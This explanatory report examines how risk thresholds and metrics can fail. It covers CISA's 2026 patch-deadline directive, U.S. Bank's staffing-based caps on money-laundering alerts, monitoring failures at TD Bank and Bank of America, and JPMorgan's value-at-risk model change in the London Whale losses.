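None of the four questions concerns what the system is for. A server that publishes a canteen menu and one that pays disability benefits get the same deadline if they run the same software and are equally exposed. According to the directive, it will increase "mission readiness" across government, but its grid does not include a system's importance to the mission. CISA's 2022 SSVC tree did include the effect of an attack on an organisation's mission and on public well-being.

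There are reasons not to add a fifth question about a server's importance. Attackers can use an unimportant server to reach an important one. Importance also doesn't clearly justify a shorter deadline or a longer one. A break-in would do more harm on the benefits server than on the menu server, but so would a botched repair, because it could stop payments.

Agencies can still take the mission into account. The deadlines are maximums, so an agency can fix the benefits server on the first day and the menu server on the third. It can also change one of the answers that determine the deadline. Taking a system off the internet extends the deadline for an unlisted, automatable, total-control flaw from three days to 60, and Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk* confirms that deadlines change with the facts. An agency with "severe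 difficulty implementing a specific patch" can also contact CISA, according to Wiley Rein.

Cloud companies that serve the government face similar rules from the same day. FedRAMP (2026) had planned to make its new rules on flaws mandatory in June 2027, but moved the date to 7 December 2026 because of the directive. Providers that miss the date can keep their certification under a corrective plan until 7 March 2027, after which FedRAMP will revoke it. The rules leave some room for judgement. A provider can protect a system so that attackers can no longer reach the flaw from the internet or automate an attack, and can miss a deadline for a listed flaw if it has "valid technical reasons".

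Some companies objected that they lacked the resources to fix exploitable flaws within days. FedRAMP's director, Pete Waterman, replied that companies unable to fix dangerous flaws quickly shouldn't be allowed to sell to federal agencies (SC Media, *FedRAMP director warns tech companies against selling to federal agencies*, 2026).

### Four flaws in one hospital company

A private company that adopts the deadlines voluntarily has more freedom, but it can't ask CISA for an exception. Suppose a hospital company learns of four flaws on the same morning, all with fixes available.

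| Invented system | CVSS score | Exposed? | In KEV? | Automatable? | Control | Directive's deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old laboratory archive | 9.8 | No | No | Yes | Total | 60 days |
| Intensive-care monitoring server | 8.8 | No | Yes | Yes | Total | 3 days + forensic triage |
| Appointment website | 7.5 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partial | 3 days |
| Billing portal | 6.5 | Yes | No | No | Partial | 60 days |

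The table lists the flaws by severity, with the archive first. Under the directive, the monitoring server and the appointment website come first, while the archive and the billing portal both have 60-day deadlines. The company then considers factors that neither ranking includes.

The company plans to shut down the archive in five weeks. Testing and installing the fix would take two days of work on a system with a month left to run. Shutting it down on day 35 removes the flaw and still meets the 60-day deadline. But if CISA adds the flaw to the KEV catalogue before then, the deadline drops to three days and forensic triage is required. The company therefore needs to know in advance whether it could shut the archive down early.

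The billing portal holds payment records for 200,000 patients. If someone stole them, the company would have to notify its regulator and every patient. An outside audit of the portal also begins in two weeks. The fix takes one evening, so the company schedules it for day 6 instead of using the full 60 days. The appointment website still comes first despite the audit, because attackers can break into it now.

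Restarting the monitoring server would leave intensive care without central monitoring for several hours. To restart it safely by day 3, the company would have to move patients to another hospital, which would cost $60,000. Backup equipment arrives on day 9, and restarting after that would cost almost nothing extra.

The choice between fixing the server on day 3 and fixing it on day 9 depends on the chance of a break-in during those six days. If a break-in would cost $5 million, moving the patients is worthwhile only if that chance exceeds $60,000 divided by $5 million, or 1.2%. The security team estimates the chance at 3% if the server stays on the hospital's ordinary network and 0.2% if they cut it off from everything except the monitors, so waiting is reasonable only if they cut it off. This calculation leaves out the danger to patients. A doctor has to weigh the danger of moving critically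 ill patients against the danger of an attacker controlling the monitoring system.

| Invented system | Place by severity | Place by directive | The company's plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appointment website | 3 | 2 | Fix on day 1 |
| Billing portal | 4 | Joint 3 | Fix on day 6 |
| Intensive-care monitoring server | 2 | 1 | Cut off and start triage on day 1, fix on day 9 |
| Old laboratory archive | 1 | Joint 3 | Shut down on day 35 |

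The forensic triage of the monitoring server can't wait until day 9. If it finds an intruder, the 0.2% estimate no longer applies and the company has to consider moving the patients at once.

### Who signs, and what goes on record

Only the monitoring server misses its deadline. The six-day delay is an override. The analyst who worked out the deadline should not approve the delay, because an analyst can estimate the chance of a break-in but isn't responsible for what happens to the ward.

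Maryland's *Binding Operational Directive 2026-03-06* (Khona, 2026) gives state agencies seven days, unless the notice sets another period, to fix a KEV flaw on a system open to the internet, disconnect the system, request an extension or formally accept the risk. An agency can accept the risk if no fix exists or if the system is too critical to its mission to disconnect, a factor missing from the federal grid. It must then describe the other protections it has put in place.

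In Maryland, the head of the agency, or a deputy with executive authority, signs a memo accepting the risk. The state's chief information security officer then approves or rejects the memo and can order the agency to disconnect the system. Even with a signed memo, the agency must still fix the flaw. The state's security office counts the flaw as fixed only when its own scan of the system confirms it.

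In the hospital company, the chief operating officer could sign for the delay once the head of intensive care agrees, and the head of security could approve or refuse it. Their record should contain:

- the deadline the company will miss, the new date and the reason for the delay
- the estimates of 0.2% and 3%, and who made them
- the protections in place until day 9, and who checks that they work
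- the result of the forensic triage
- the events that would end the agreement, such as a sign of intrusion or a late delivery of the backup equipment

The archive needs a shorter entry with its shutdown date and a named owner, because projects to retire old systems often run late. If the shutdown is delayed past day 60, or CISA lists the flaw and the company can't act within three days, the delay also counts as an override and needs the same signatures. Fixing the billing portal early needs no special approval.

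Written reasons also let the company learn from its overrides. After a year, it can check how many temporary protections failed and how many delays planned for six days lasted two months. An executive's signature offers little protection if they approve fifty such memos a month without reading them.

### When the figures improve and the danger stays

CISA officials justified the shorter deadlines partly with figures from Verizon's 2026 Data Breach Investigations Report. CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way* reports that organisations fully fixed only 26% of KEV flaws in 2025, down from 38% a year earlier, and that the median time to fix one completely rose to 43 days. Since most flaws were not fully fixed, the median presumably covers only those that were, and doesn't show how long the others stayed open.

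A company that tracks its own average closing time can be misled in the same way. Suppose an invented security team reports these results for two quarters:

| | First quarter | Second quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Routine flaws found | 100 | 300 |
| Routine flaws fixed | 80, in 20 days on average | 300, in 10 days on average |
| Dangerous flaws found | 10 | 10 |
| Dangerous flaws fixed | 10, in 10 days on average | 0 |
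| Share of all flaws fixed | 82% | 97% |
| Average time to fix | 19 days | 10 days |

The team fixed more than three times as many flaws in the second quarter, and the average time to fix one fell by almost half. Yet all ten of that quarter's dangerous flaws are still open. They don't raise the average because it includes only flaws that have been fixed. The team may have done nothing dishonest. Automatic browser updates could account for most of the 300 fixes, and each of the ten dangerous flaws may have needed a restart that another department refused.

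Tenable's *How CISA BOD 26-04 redefines vulnerability management metrics for security leaders* recommends reporting separate figures for each deadline group and the share of KEV flaws the organisation has fixed. With separate figures, the invented team would have to report that it had fixed none of the flaws due in three days. The report should also give the age of the oldest open flaw in each group, which keeps rising until someone fixes that flaw.

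Goodhart's law also applies to deadline figures once people are rewarded for them. An agency has most control over the answer to whether a system is exposed to the internet, and changing that answer from "yes" to "no" lengthens the deadline for every unlisted flaw on the system. The agency can make this change honestly by taking the system off the internet, which lowers the risk, but mislabelling the system in a database improves the figures just as much without reducing the risk.

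CISA can catch some of this by scanning agencies' networks from outside. IANS Research's *Prep for CISA's New Patch Requirements and Timelines* (2026) reports that many agencies had blocked the addresses CISA scans from and now have to unblock them.

Even a genuine fix within three days can leave a system unsafe, because installing a patch generally doesn't remove an attacker who is already inside, as Security Boulevard's *CISA to Require Federal Agencies to Patch Some Vulnerabilities Within 3 Days* (2026) explains. CISA's guidance, which Inside Privacy summarises, therefore recommends collecting evidence before patching and finishing a triage report within 72 hours of the flaw's listing. A team judged only on patching speed has a reason to skip collecting evidence, since doing so delays the patch and might reveal much more work.

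### Fixed deadlines or discretion

The main argument for fixed deadlines is speed. Butera argues that defenders can't take weeks to fix systems that attackers can break into automatically, and the directive warns that attackers' use of AI may leave even less time. A fixed deadline also means that a security team doesn't have to negotiate every restart with a department that would rather wait. Such negotiations tend to favour delay, because downtime disrupts the department immediately, while a break-in is uncertain and may harm someone else. Auditors can also check whether a team met a deadline more easily than whether its judgement was sound.

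The directive also saves agencies a lot of work. CISA tried the grid on one large civilian agency and found that only 1% of its "vulnerability instances" had to be fixed within three days, while more than 60% could wait for the next upgrade, according to Nextgov's *CISA directive revamps how agencies prioritize vulnerable systems* (2026). An instance seems to mean one flaw on one machine, so at that rate an agency with 200,000 instances would still have 2,000 to fix within three days. CISA has published this result for only one agency, and others may have many more exposed systems.

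Critics doubt that agencies can meet the deadlines. Tod Beardsley, who used to run the KEV catalogue at CISA, expects three-day deadlines to be frequent and wrote on LinkedIn that he was "dubious" that more than a hundred agencies could meet them, CyberScoop reports. Carpenter expects particular trouble in large organisations where a committee must approve every change. Wiley Rein calls the deadlines "bordering on unrealistic", notes that the guidance doesn't cover flaws with no available patch, and warns that people may mistake the federal schedule for a standard for every company. IANS Research found the deadlines shorter than those of most mature companies.

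The three-day deadline is partly a judgement about staffing. When reporters asked Butera whether it was realistic, he said CISA had chosen three days over 24 hours because three days was fast and agencies could meet it. A company with a night shift and tested backups might reasonably choose one day for its public website. A factory that can stop its machines only once a month might need longer, with strong protections in the meantime.

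Discretion is most useful when staff know something that the four answers leave out, such as the state of the intensive-care ward. A heavy workload alone is a poor reason for delay, because staff are busy every week. The hospital company can get most of the benefit of both approaches by treating the deadlines as the default, letting staff act sooner without permission and requiring senior signatures for anything later. This works only if exceptions are rare enough for the people signing to examine each one. If half the flaws due in three days need a signature, more careful memos won't help, because the company either lacks the staff to meet its deadlines or has set them badly.

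CISA was already setting very short deadlines before the new deadlines took effect. On Tuesday 27 October 2026, DiMolfetta reported an order to fix flaws that could let attackers take over government web servers without a password (*Federal agencies have until Thursday to fix website security flaws*, 2026). It was still unclear how many attacks had succeeded. Carpenter notes that CISA has committed to reviewing the directive's results regularly and adjusting it, so agencies will have a chance to show where three days was too short.

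## Money-laundering alerts: how U.S. Bank fitted its thresholds to its staff

Banks in the United States have to report payments they suspect of moving or hiding the proceeds of crime. A large bank handles too many payments for people to read, so software picks out the ones that staff will examine. From at least 2009 until July 2014, U.S. Bank, one of the country's largest, limited the number of payments its software picked out to what a small team could handle.

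### From payment to report

The Bank Secrecy Act is the main US law against money laundering. The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the US Treasury, enforces it, and another Treasury bureau, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), inspects national banks. According to FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2026), a bank must file a suspicious activity report when transactions total at least $5,000 and the bank knows, suspects or has reason to suspect that they are improper. For example, the money may come from crime, or the payment may be unusual for that customer and have no reasonable explanation that the bank knows of. The bank generally has 30 days to file after first detecting the facts.

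The Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts* in the case of TD Bank, another large US bank, describes the usual process. Software runs transactions through a series of rules, which banks call scenarios or queries. When an account meets a rule's conditions, such as cash deposits of more than $10,000 within five days, the software raises an alert. An analyst reads the alert and either closes it or passes it on for investigation or reporting.

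Some banks add a risk score to their alerts. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2026) describes the system at Bank of America. Software grouped related alerts, scored each group and sent those with 20 points or more to investigators. A group below 20 could gain points if more alerts came in. Otherwise, its alerts expired after 13 months without being investigated.

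Bank investigators may also ask customers about the purpose of a payment or the source of their money, provided the investigators don't reveal that a report exists. US regulators confirmed this in September 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026).

### Quotas for alerts

U.S. Bank monitored transactions with a commercial program called Searchspace. FinCEN's *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018) describes how the bank set the program to produce a fixed number of alerts each month. The bank also had 22 rules for raising alerts, and it capped the alerts from the six that raised the most. The alerts in the fixed monthly batch were called "security blanket" alerts, according to *U.S. Bancorp Enters into Deferred Prosecution Agreement and Related Resolutions* (2018), a summary of the case by the law firm Paul, Weiss.

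When a bank caps its alerts, it decides how many payments staff will review, and that number determines the threshold. For much of the period, U.S. Bank had between 25 and 30 investigators. It still had only 30 in 2012, when its assets exceeded $340 billion. One employee noted that the number of alerts reviewed was increasingly "based solely on staffing levels".

Two other practices reduced the work. Once an account had triggered an alert, the software blocked new rule-based alerts on that account for 90 days, however suspicious the later activity looked and even if the first alert had led to a report. A limited review of three rules in 2013 found that this had suppressed about 6,888 "productive" alerts. The bank also left many alerts unreviewed. In June 2013 its system raised alerts on the wire transfers of more than 57,000 customers (possibly including duplicates), and staff reviewed fewer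 than 100 of them.

### Testing below the threshold

A bank can check whether its threshold is too high by looking at a few of the cases it normally ignores. U.S. Bank did this from 2007 until April 2012. Below-threshold testing has four steps:

1. Staff draw a sample of cases that fall just under the threshold.
2. Investigators review them as if they were ordinary alerts.
3. The bank works out what share of the sample led to a suspicious activity report.
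4. If the share is high, the bank lowers the threshold and tests again just below the new one.

In November 2011, U.S. Bank's staff concluded that, on average, 50% of the transactions they had tested over the past year had led to a report. Some employees wanted to lower the thresholds, but the bank ended the tests instead. FinCEN concluded that the bank did so because the tests showed it was failing to deal with an ongoing problem.

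An outside consultant later found a similar pattern. The consultant sampled 68 accounts that the rules had flagged in 2013 but that fell below the alert limits, and could find no reasonable explanation for the activity in 26 of them (38%). The sample was small, and "no reasonable explanation" is a looser standard than the one for filing a report.

The share of reportable cases among everything the bank ignored was probably lower than the 50% found in the test, which sampled only cases just under the limit, where the share should be highest. When U.S. Bank later re-examined old transactions, it generated 24,179 new alerts and filed 2,121 reports, or about one for every 11 alerts. This ratio isn't directly comparable with the 50% figure, because the re-examination covered other failings as well as the caps, and one report can cover several alerts.

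The law gives banks an incentive not to test for cases their alerts miss. A bank must report what it has "reason to suspect", and a test that finds many reportable cases gives it a reason. The SEC used this argument against Merrill Lynch, Bank of America's brokerage, whose own samples had shown that some low-scoring groups would lead to reports. A bank that stops testing has the same duty to report, but it no longer produces evidence against itself. Regulators can weaken this incentive by treating the end of testing as a failure in itself, as FinCEN did with U.S. Bank.

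### When transactions double

A fixed cap on alerts becomes stricter as a bank grows, even if nobody changes a setting. Suppose a bank scores unusual payments from 0 to 100 and has enough investigators for 600 alerts a month. A year later, it has twice as many customers, who behave as the earlier ones did.

| Score | Share that deserve a report | Payments a month, first year | Payments a month, second year |
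|---|---|---|---|
| 90–100 | 60% | 100 | 200 |
| 80–89 | 40% | 200 | 400 |
| 70–79 | 30% | 300 | 600 |

In the first year, the 600 alerts cover every payment that scores 70 or more. Investigators file 60, 80 and 90 reports from the three bands, or 230 a month. In the second year, the quota covers only payments that score 80 or more, so nobody reviews a payment that scores 75, even though it is as suspicious as a payment with that score was a year earlier.

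The monthly figures still improve. Investigators now file 280 reports, and precision rises from 38% to 47% because they see only the highest-scoring payments. There is no backlog. Yet each month the bank misses 180 payments that should be reported and that the old threshold would have caught, so its recall among payments scoring 70 or more has dropped from 100% to 61%.

The bank could uncover the problem with a small below-threshold test. If investigators reviewed 50 of the payments scoring 70 to 79, about 15 would probably deserve a report. Because the sample is small, they could infer only that the true share was probably between 19% and 44%, or about 115 to 260 missed reports a month. To restore the old threshold, the bank would need twice as many investigators or a way to review each alert in half the time.

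In 2009 the officer who ran U.S. Bank's anti-money-laundering work projected that alerts would rise by 47% and inquiries from law enforcement by 123%, while staff numbers stayed about the same.

### Warnings that went nowhere

The same officer told the chief compliance officer in December 2009 that staff were "stretched dangerously thin" and that the bank needed to work through more alerts. The officer warned that a regulator could "very easily argue" that the test results should lead to more reviews. In April 2010 the officer wrote again and asked to discuss hiring. The chief compliance officer chose to fit the amount of monitoring to what the existing staff could handle.

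The OCC warned the bank several times against matching its monitoring to its resources. In 2012, the programme's outgoing officials discouraged their successors from removing or disclosing the caps, and told them that regulators already knew about the bank's methods and had at least tacitly approved them. That December, the new anti-money-laundering officer emailed concerns about unmonitored money transfers at branches. The chief compliance officer dismissed them and criticised the new officer for putting them in an email. In 2013, employees prepared slides for the chief executive that listed the caps as a weakness, but the chief compliance officer deleted the references.

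The people closest to the alerts therefore understood the problem, but they couldn't hire investigators or lower the thresholds themselves. Investigators could decide whether a payment that triggered an alert was suspicious, but had no say over the thousands that never did. FinCEN holds that naming an officer to run the programme doesn't satisfy the law if that person lacks the authority, resources or time to do the job.

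Staff who lacked the authority to change the caps could still have told the regulator about them. But compliance employees consistently withheld information from regulators unless asked for it, largely on the chief compliance officer's instructions. In a 2013 memo, one anti-money-laundering officer described the programme as using "smoke and mirrors" on the OCC. The caps ended in 2014, the same year that a new chief risk officer's concerns led the bank to hire outside lawyers to review its monitoring.

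FinCEN also fined Michael LaFontaine, the bank's former chief operational risk officer, $450,000. According to FinCEN, two subordinates had told him that the caps made the system inadequate, and he had received the memos about overstretched staff.

### Who paid for the missed alerts

When U.S. Bank reviewed old transactions, it found that suppressing alerts had kept it from reporting more than $318 million in suspicious activity. It filed 1,528 late reports on these transactions. The number of missed reports must be higher, because the reviews covered six-month periods and the caps had lasted at least five years. The bank also filed late reports concerning high-risk customers, cash services and money transfers at branches.

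In February 2018 the bank and its parent company agreed to pay $613 million. Paul, Weiss explain how the regulators credited some penalties against others:

| Recipient | Amount |
|---|---|
| Department of Justice (forfeiture) | $453 million |
| OCC | $75 million |
| FinCEN ($185 million, less $115 million credited) | $70 million |
| Federal Reserve | $15 million |

The caps don't account for all of this. The bank had also failed to report a customer, Scott Tucker, who used it to launder more than $2 billion from an illegal lending scheme.

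By 2018 the bank had 228 people whose duties included investigating alerts. Assuming a cost of $100,000 a year each, 200 more investigators would have cost the bank $100 million over five years. It paid $613 million in penalties and more than $200 million to improve its programme. The caps look like a bad decision even financially, but only because regulators discovered them.

A bank that misses money laundering may lose nothing, whereas a company that leaves a software flaw open usually bears much of the loss from a break-in. The harm falls on the victims of the crimes that produced the money, and the bank may even earn fees from the customer. If the bank sets its threshold by comparing the cost of a review with its own avoidable loss, it will review too few payments. Penalties correct some of this shortfall if bankers expect regulators to find out.

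### The same failure at two larger cases

TD Bank's executives knew about the U.S. Bank settlement. The officer responsible for Bank Secrecy Act compliance told an internal committee that TD tested below each of its thresholds, whereas U.S. Bank had ignored or stopped such tests. But the Department of Justice found that TD had effectively stopped testing by the beginning of 2018, and tested only one of its roughly 40 rules from then until 2022.

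TD expected every department to keep its budget flat from year to year. It spent less on US anti-money-laundering work in 2021 than in 2018, although its profits grew by about 26%. The officer who ran the US programme needed a superior's approval for its budget and for every hire. TD made few changes to its rules, and with most of them it deliberately reduced the number of alerts.

TD's largest gap was the transactions it never put through its rules. Between January 2018 and April 2024, its automated system left out 92% of transactions by volume and 74% by value, or more than $18.3 trillion. These included domestic electronic transfers between banks and most cheques. Many of these payments carried little risk, but below-threshold testing couldn't have found the riskier ones, because it samples only activity that the rules already cover.

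Even some monitored payments had little chance of raising an alert. In 2020 TD added Zelle, a service for sending money by phone, to two rules written for wire transfers. The rules raised an alert for more than $10,000 in deposits or $9,000 in transfers within five days. Personal customers could move at most $10,000 through Zelle in 30 days, so Zelle payments alone could hardly ever trigger the rules. Executives still told the OCC that the bank was monitoring Zelle.

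Human review failed at TD too. Reports throughout 2020 highlighted one laundering network's extraordinary purchases of bank cheques, most of them with cash. The compliance officer was the only person receiving the reports, but she didn't read them carefully because she assumed that other executives were getting them as well. In all, three networks moved more than $670 million through the bank. In 2024, FinCEN imposed a $1.3 billion penalty and four years of independent monitoring.

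Bank of America kept testing but didn't lower its threshold of 20 until December 2023. From at least April 2020, its samples showed that some groups of alerts scoring below 20 would often lead to reports, in some instances more often than groups at or above 20. The score was therefore ranking some cases in the wrong order, and investigators could have filed more reports in the same hours by reviewing different cases. The bank's subsidiary Merrill Lynch paid the SEC $7.5 million in June 2026 without admitting the findings.

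The wider case against Bank of America also concerned staffing. An order from the OCC (2024) faulted the bank's thresholds for opening investigations and the resources it gave to those investigations. In October 2026 the OCC fined the bank $750 million, the largest penalty in the agency's history. The bank had known for years that it wasn't passing potentially suspicious activity to investigators, according to *OCC Hits Bank of America With Record $750 Million Penalty* (2026). FinCEN imposed a $1.2 billion penalty and credited the OCC's fine against that amount, according to MLex's *Bank of America fined $1.2bn for anti-money laundering, sanctions failures*.

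### Too many reports or too few

Many people in banking and government have the opposite worry, that banks file too many reports of little use. A missed report can lead to a penalty, while an unnecessary one takes only some staff time, so cautious banks have reason to report whenever they are in doubt. Low thresholds also put more innocent customers under suspicion and leave staff less time for good alerts. In 2019 a consultant told TD that outdated settings were producing so many alerts that staff had less time for high-risk customers and transactions.

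The evidence against U.S. Bank doesn't settle this argument, because the bank's tests counted how many cases led to a report, which is a proxy for how many would have helped to stop or punish a crime. FinCEN describes some of the late reports as revealing "troubling potential criminal activity", but doesn't say how many led to an investigation or a conviction.

In April 2026 FinCEN and three other US regulators proposed to change how they judge anti-money-laundering programmes. FinCEN says banks could move resources from lower-risk customers and activities to higher-risk ones, and that the rules would put effectiveness ahead of "mere technical compliance". Once a bank had properly set up a programme, its regulator could take certain actions only over the most serious failures in running it. The regulator would also have to consult FinCEN first.

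The public could comment until 9 June, and the Federal Reserve proposed matching rules in July. None of the rules was final by 26 October 2026, when Morrison Foerster still described them as proposals.

The proposal could help a bank that wants to spend less time on harmless payments. It wouldn't obviously excuse what U.S. Bank did, because the bank capped the alerts from its busiest rules to save on staff and kept the caps after its own tests found many reportable cases. But a bank could more easily present a staffing limit as a decision to focus on higher risks. Parts of TD's programme looked adequate on paper, and regulators might find it harder to act against a similar bank before its failures became serious. A bank that keeps sampling the cases it ignores can at least show whether they are low-risk.

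### Software that closes alerts

Banks can also reduce the work by having software close alerts before anybody reads them. FinCEN has long supported new technology in principle. When it fined LaFontaine, its director said the agency "encourages technological innovations" but banks must use them properly. Its summary of the 2026 proposal doesn't mention AI or explain how examiners would judge software that closes alerts by itself.

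In May 2026 the OCC announced an order against Community Federal Savings Bank in New York. The bank's triage system had "auto-closed a very high percentage of all ingested alerts", including some that needed further review, according to the law firm Willkie's *OCC orders NY-based bank to improve AML compliance controls* (2026). The bank neither admitted nor denied the findings. Willkie calls the system automated but does not say whether it used AI, and gives no error rate. The case is therefore weak evidence about how well AI models sort alerts, and a good model might make fewer mistakes than a tired analyst.

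A high closing rate alone doesn't show that a system is faulty, since most alerts may be false. The bank has to check a sample of the closed alerts, just as it would test below a threshold. Suppose software closes 9,000 of 10,000 alerts a month and leaves 1,000 for analysts. If investigators reread a random 300 of the closed alerts and find six that needed further review, the error rate is about 2%, or roughly 180 wrongly closed alerts a month. Rereading 300 alerts would add 30% to the number that people review, and a bank has to allow for this when it estimates how many staff the software will save.

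## Trading losses: how JPMorgan's risk measure fell while its risk grew

U.S. Bank kept its alerts down by capping them, but a bank can also meet a risk limit by changing the model that measures the risk. JPMorgan Chase, the largest US bank, did this in January 2012, when one of its offices was over its limit for trading risk. The new model halved the office's reported risk. The office's traders kept adding to their positions, and by the end of the year they had lost at least $6.2 billion.

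A task force of JPMorgan managers published an account of the losses in January 2013. The US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations published another, *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades*, in March. Its title refers to the "London Whale", a nickname for the trader behind the largest positions.

### What value at risk measures

Value at risk (VaR) is an estimate of the loss that a portfolio will not exceed over a given period, with a given probability. If a portfolio has a one-day 99% VaR of $10 million, its losses should exceed $10 million on about one trading day in a hundred. JPMorgan's limits used 95% VaR, which losses should exceed on about one trading day in twenty.

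One common way to calculate VaR is to work out what a bank's current positions would have gained or lost on each of, say, the last 500 trading days, and rank the results. Five days are 1% of 500, so the 99% VaR is roughly the fifth-largest loss. If that loss is $10 million, VaR is $10 million whether the largest loss was $12 million or $900 million. Rockafellar and Uryasev, in *Conditional VaR for General Loss Distributions*, object that VaR gives only a lower bound for the worst losses and has "a bias toward optimism".

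Banks set VaR limits for groups of traders, and a breach should lead someone to question or reduce the positions. The limit works like the thresholds for software flaws and payments, except that traders choose their positions every day and know how the bank will score them.

### A breach and a new model

JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office invested about $350 billion in deposits that the bank had not lent out. One of its portfolios held credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies repay their debts. The bank described this portfolio as protection, because it would gain if many borrowers defaulted. During 2011 the portfolio's net size, measured by the face value of its contracts, grew from $4 billion to $51 billion.

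In December 2011 the bank told the office to reduce its risk-weighted assets. Regulators use this total, in which riskier assets count for more, to set how much capital a bank must have to absorb losses. A bank normally lowers the total by selling risky assets. The traders instead bought new contracts that would gain when the old ones lost, expecting the two sides to offset each other in the capital calculation. This made the portfolio larger. By the end of March 2012 its net size was $157 billion, and it no longer protected the bank against defaults.

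The portfolio's growth also pushed the whole bank over its VaR limit of $125 million in January. Chief executive Jamie Dimon and the chief risk officer approved a temporary limit of $140 million. Meanwhile, the office was seeking approval for a new VaR model, which its staff expected to produce a much lower figure. The bank approved the model at the end of the month, and the office's VaR fell from $132 million to $66 million. This ended the breach, although the traders had not reduced their positions.

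A risk limit becomes looser if it stays the same when a new model gives lower readings. If the new model gives half the old reading, a limit of $100 million allows positions that would have measured $200 million under the old model. The bank could have kept the limit equally strict by halving it on the day the new model took effect.

The portfolio lost $100 million in January, $69 million in February and $550 million in March. On 10 May the bank withdrew the new model and went back to the old one. This raised the office's average VaR for the first quarter to $129 million, from the $67 million the bank had reported to investors.

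The $6.2 billion loss was far larger than even $129 million because one-day VaR covers an ordinary bad day, and these losses built up over months in positions too large to sell quickly. A correct VaR would have kept the office in breach of its limit while the portfolio was still much smaller, though it could not have predicted the final loss.

### The spreadsheet

The new model ran on a series of Excel spreadsheets, and staff copied data from one to the next by hand. One formula contained an error that lowered VaR, according to Treasury & Risk's *Spreadsheet Snags* (2013). The task force, quoted on the podcast Dear Analyst, described it as "an operational error" in calculating relative changes in hazard rates and correlations. A hazard rate is an estimate of how likely a company is to default over a short period.

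The model's developer had meant to divide each change in a rate by the average of the old and new rates, but the spreadsheet divided it by their sum, which is twice the average. If a hazard rate rose from 2.0% to 2.2%, for example, the relative change should have been 0.2 divided by 2.1, or 9.5%. The spreadsheet would have divided 0.2 by 4.2 and given 4.8%. Every relative change therefore came out half as large as it should have, and the task force concluded that the error probably halved the model's estimate of volatility.

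The reports do not show that this formula alone caused the fall from $132 million to $66 million. The new model also differed from the old one by design, and some of its developers believed that the old one overstated the risk. The task force could not establish exactly when the error entered the spreadsheet.

An internal group reviewed the model before the bank used it. According to CFO's summary of the task force report, the group found that the spreadsheet calculations were "error prone", and the bank never upgraded its systems to automate them. The task force also found that the office, while over its limit, had pressed the reviewers to finish quickly, and that this may have hurried their work.

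An error that had doubled VaR would probably not have lasted as long, because it would have forced the traders to sell and given them a reason to search the spreadsheets for a mistake. They had no such reason to look for an error in their favour. A bank can correct for this by checking a model more closely when a change lowers the reported risk of the people who asked for it.

### The warnings that remained

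VaR was one of five kinds of limit on the portfolio, and the traders broke all five. The Senate subcommittee counted more than 330 breaches of the office's limits and warning levels in the first four months of 2012. Managers mostly disregarded the breaches or ended them by raising the limit. Some staff argued that particular limits were out of date. They may have been right about some, but an outdated limit still needs to be replaced, and someone outside the trading team should choose the new figure.

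The clearest warning came from the comprehensive risk measure, which estimates how much a credit portfolio could lose over a year in a very bad case with a probability of about one in a thousand. By early March the estimate was $6.3 billion. The office's senior market risk officer wrote that the results looked like "garbage", partly because they were two to three times the earlier ones.

The eventual loss was very close to that estimate, but one close match does not prove that the measure was accurate. A loss of that size should have been extremely unlikely even if the measure was right. The risk officer could reasonably have suspected a mistake, because bad data can cause a sudden jump. But the portfolio had also grown enormously, which was an obvious explanation to rule out first. The officer dismissed the sudden rise in this measure in March, although the bank had accepted a sudden fall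 in VaR within days in January.

The staff who should have challenged the traders were in a weak position. CFO reports that the office's risk committee met infrequently and that some risk managers did not feel independent enough to question the office's practices. A new chief risk officer for the office started in early 2012 and was still learning the job while the traders built up their positions. In January 2013 JPMorgan Chase agreed to orders from the Federal Reserve and the OCC, and told investors that many of the required changes matched recommendations from its own reviews.

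### How a limit can favour the worse position

A VaR limit can increase risk even when every spreadsheet is correct. Suppose a trader can choose between two positions, each lasting a month.

| | Rare disaster | Small, more frequent loss |
|---|---|---|
| Usual result | Gain $1 million (99.2%) | Gain $0.5 million (98%) |
| Bad result | Lose $200 million (0.8%) | Lose $3 million (2%) |
| Average result | Lose $0.61 million | Gain $0.43 million |
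| 99% VaR | No loss | $3 million |

The rare-disaster position loses about $608,000 on average (0.992 × $1 million minus 0.008 × $200 million). Yet its 99% VaR shows no loss, because the disaster has a probability below 1%. The other position makes money on average and can never lose more than $3 million, but its losses are frequent enough to affect its VaR. Under a VaR limit of $2 million, the trader may therefore take only the position that loses money on average.

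The limit does not restrict the size of the bad position. A position ten times as large would gain $10 million in most months and lose $2 billion in a disaster, but its VaR would still show no loss.

Past results may not reveal the problem. The trader has a 62% chance of going five years without a disaster, and in that case would have earned the bank $60 million. A bonus based on those profits would reward the behaviour that the limit should have prevented.

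Dividing risk between desks can also hide it. If two desks each hold one rare-disaster position, and the disasters are independent with a 0.8% chance each, both desks report no loss at 99% VaR. The chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.992², or about 1.6%. Because that is above 1%, the 99% VaR of the two desks together is $199 million, a $200 million loss on one position less a $1 million gain on the other. A bank that checks only each desk's figure would miss this potential loss.

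### Models of traders under a limit

The trader in this example prefers whatever the limit allows. In *Value-at-Risk-Based Risk Management* (2001), Basak and Shapiro mathematically worked out the best strategy for an investor who dislikes losses and must keep wealth above a certain floor with a set probability. Such investors often take larger positions in risky assets than investors without a limit, and lose more when losses come.

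Protection against a severe crash is expensive because a dollar is worth most when everyone is losing money. A VaR limit lets the investor ignore a small share of outcomes, and ignoring the worst ones saves the most money. The investor therefore pays to stay at the floor in moderate downturns but leaves the crash uncovered.

Suppose a rule allows an investor with $100 million to end below $90 million in no more than 1% of cases. Without the rule, the investor would end with $85 million in a moderate downturn (a 4% chance) and $70 million in a crash (a 1% chance). To comply, the investor must end with $90 million in the moderate downturn. If the investor pays for this by accepting $60 million in a crash, the limit is met, but the worst loss grows from $30 million to $40 million. These figures are invented, but they follow the pattern that Basak and Shapiro derived.

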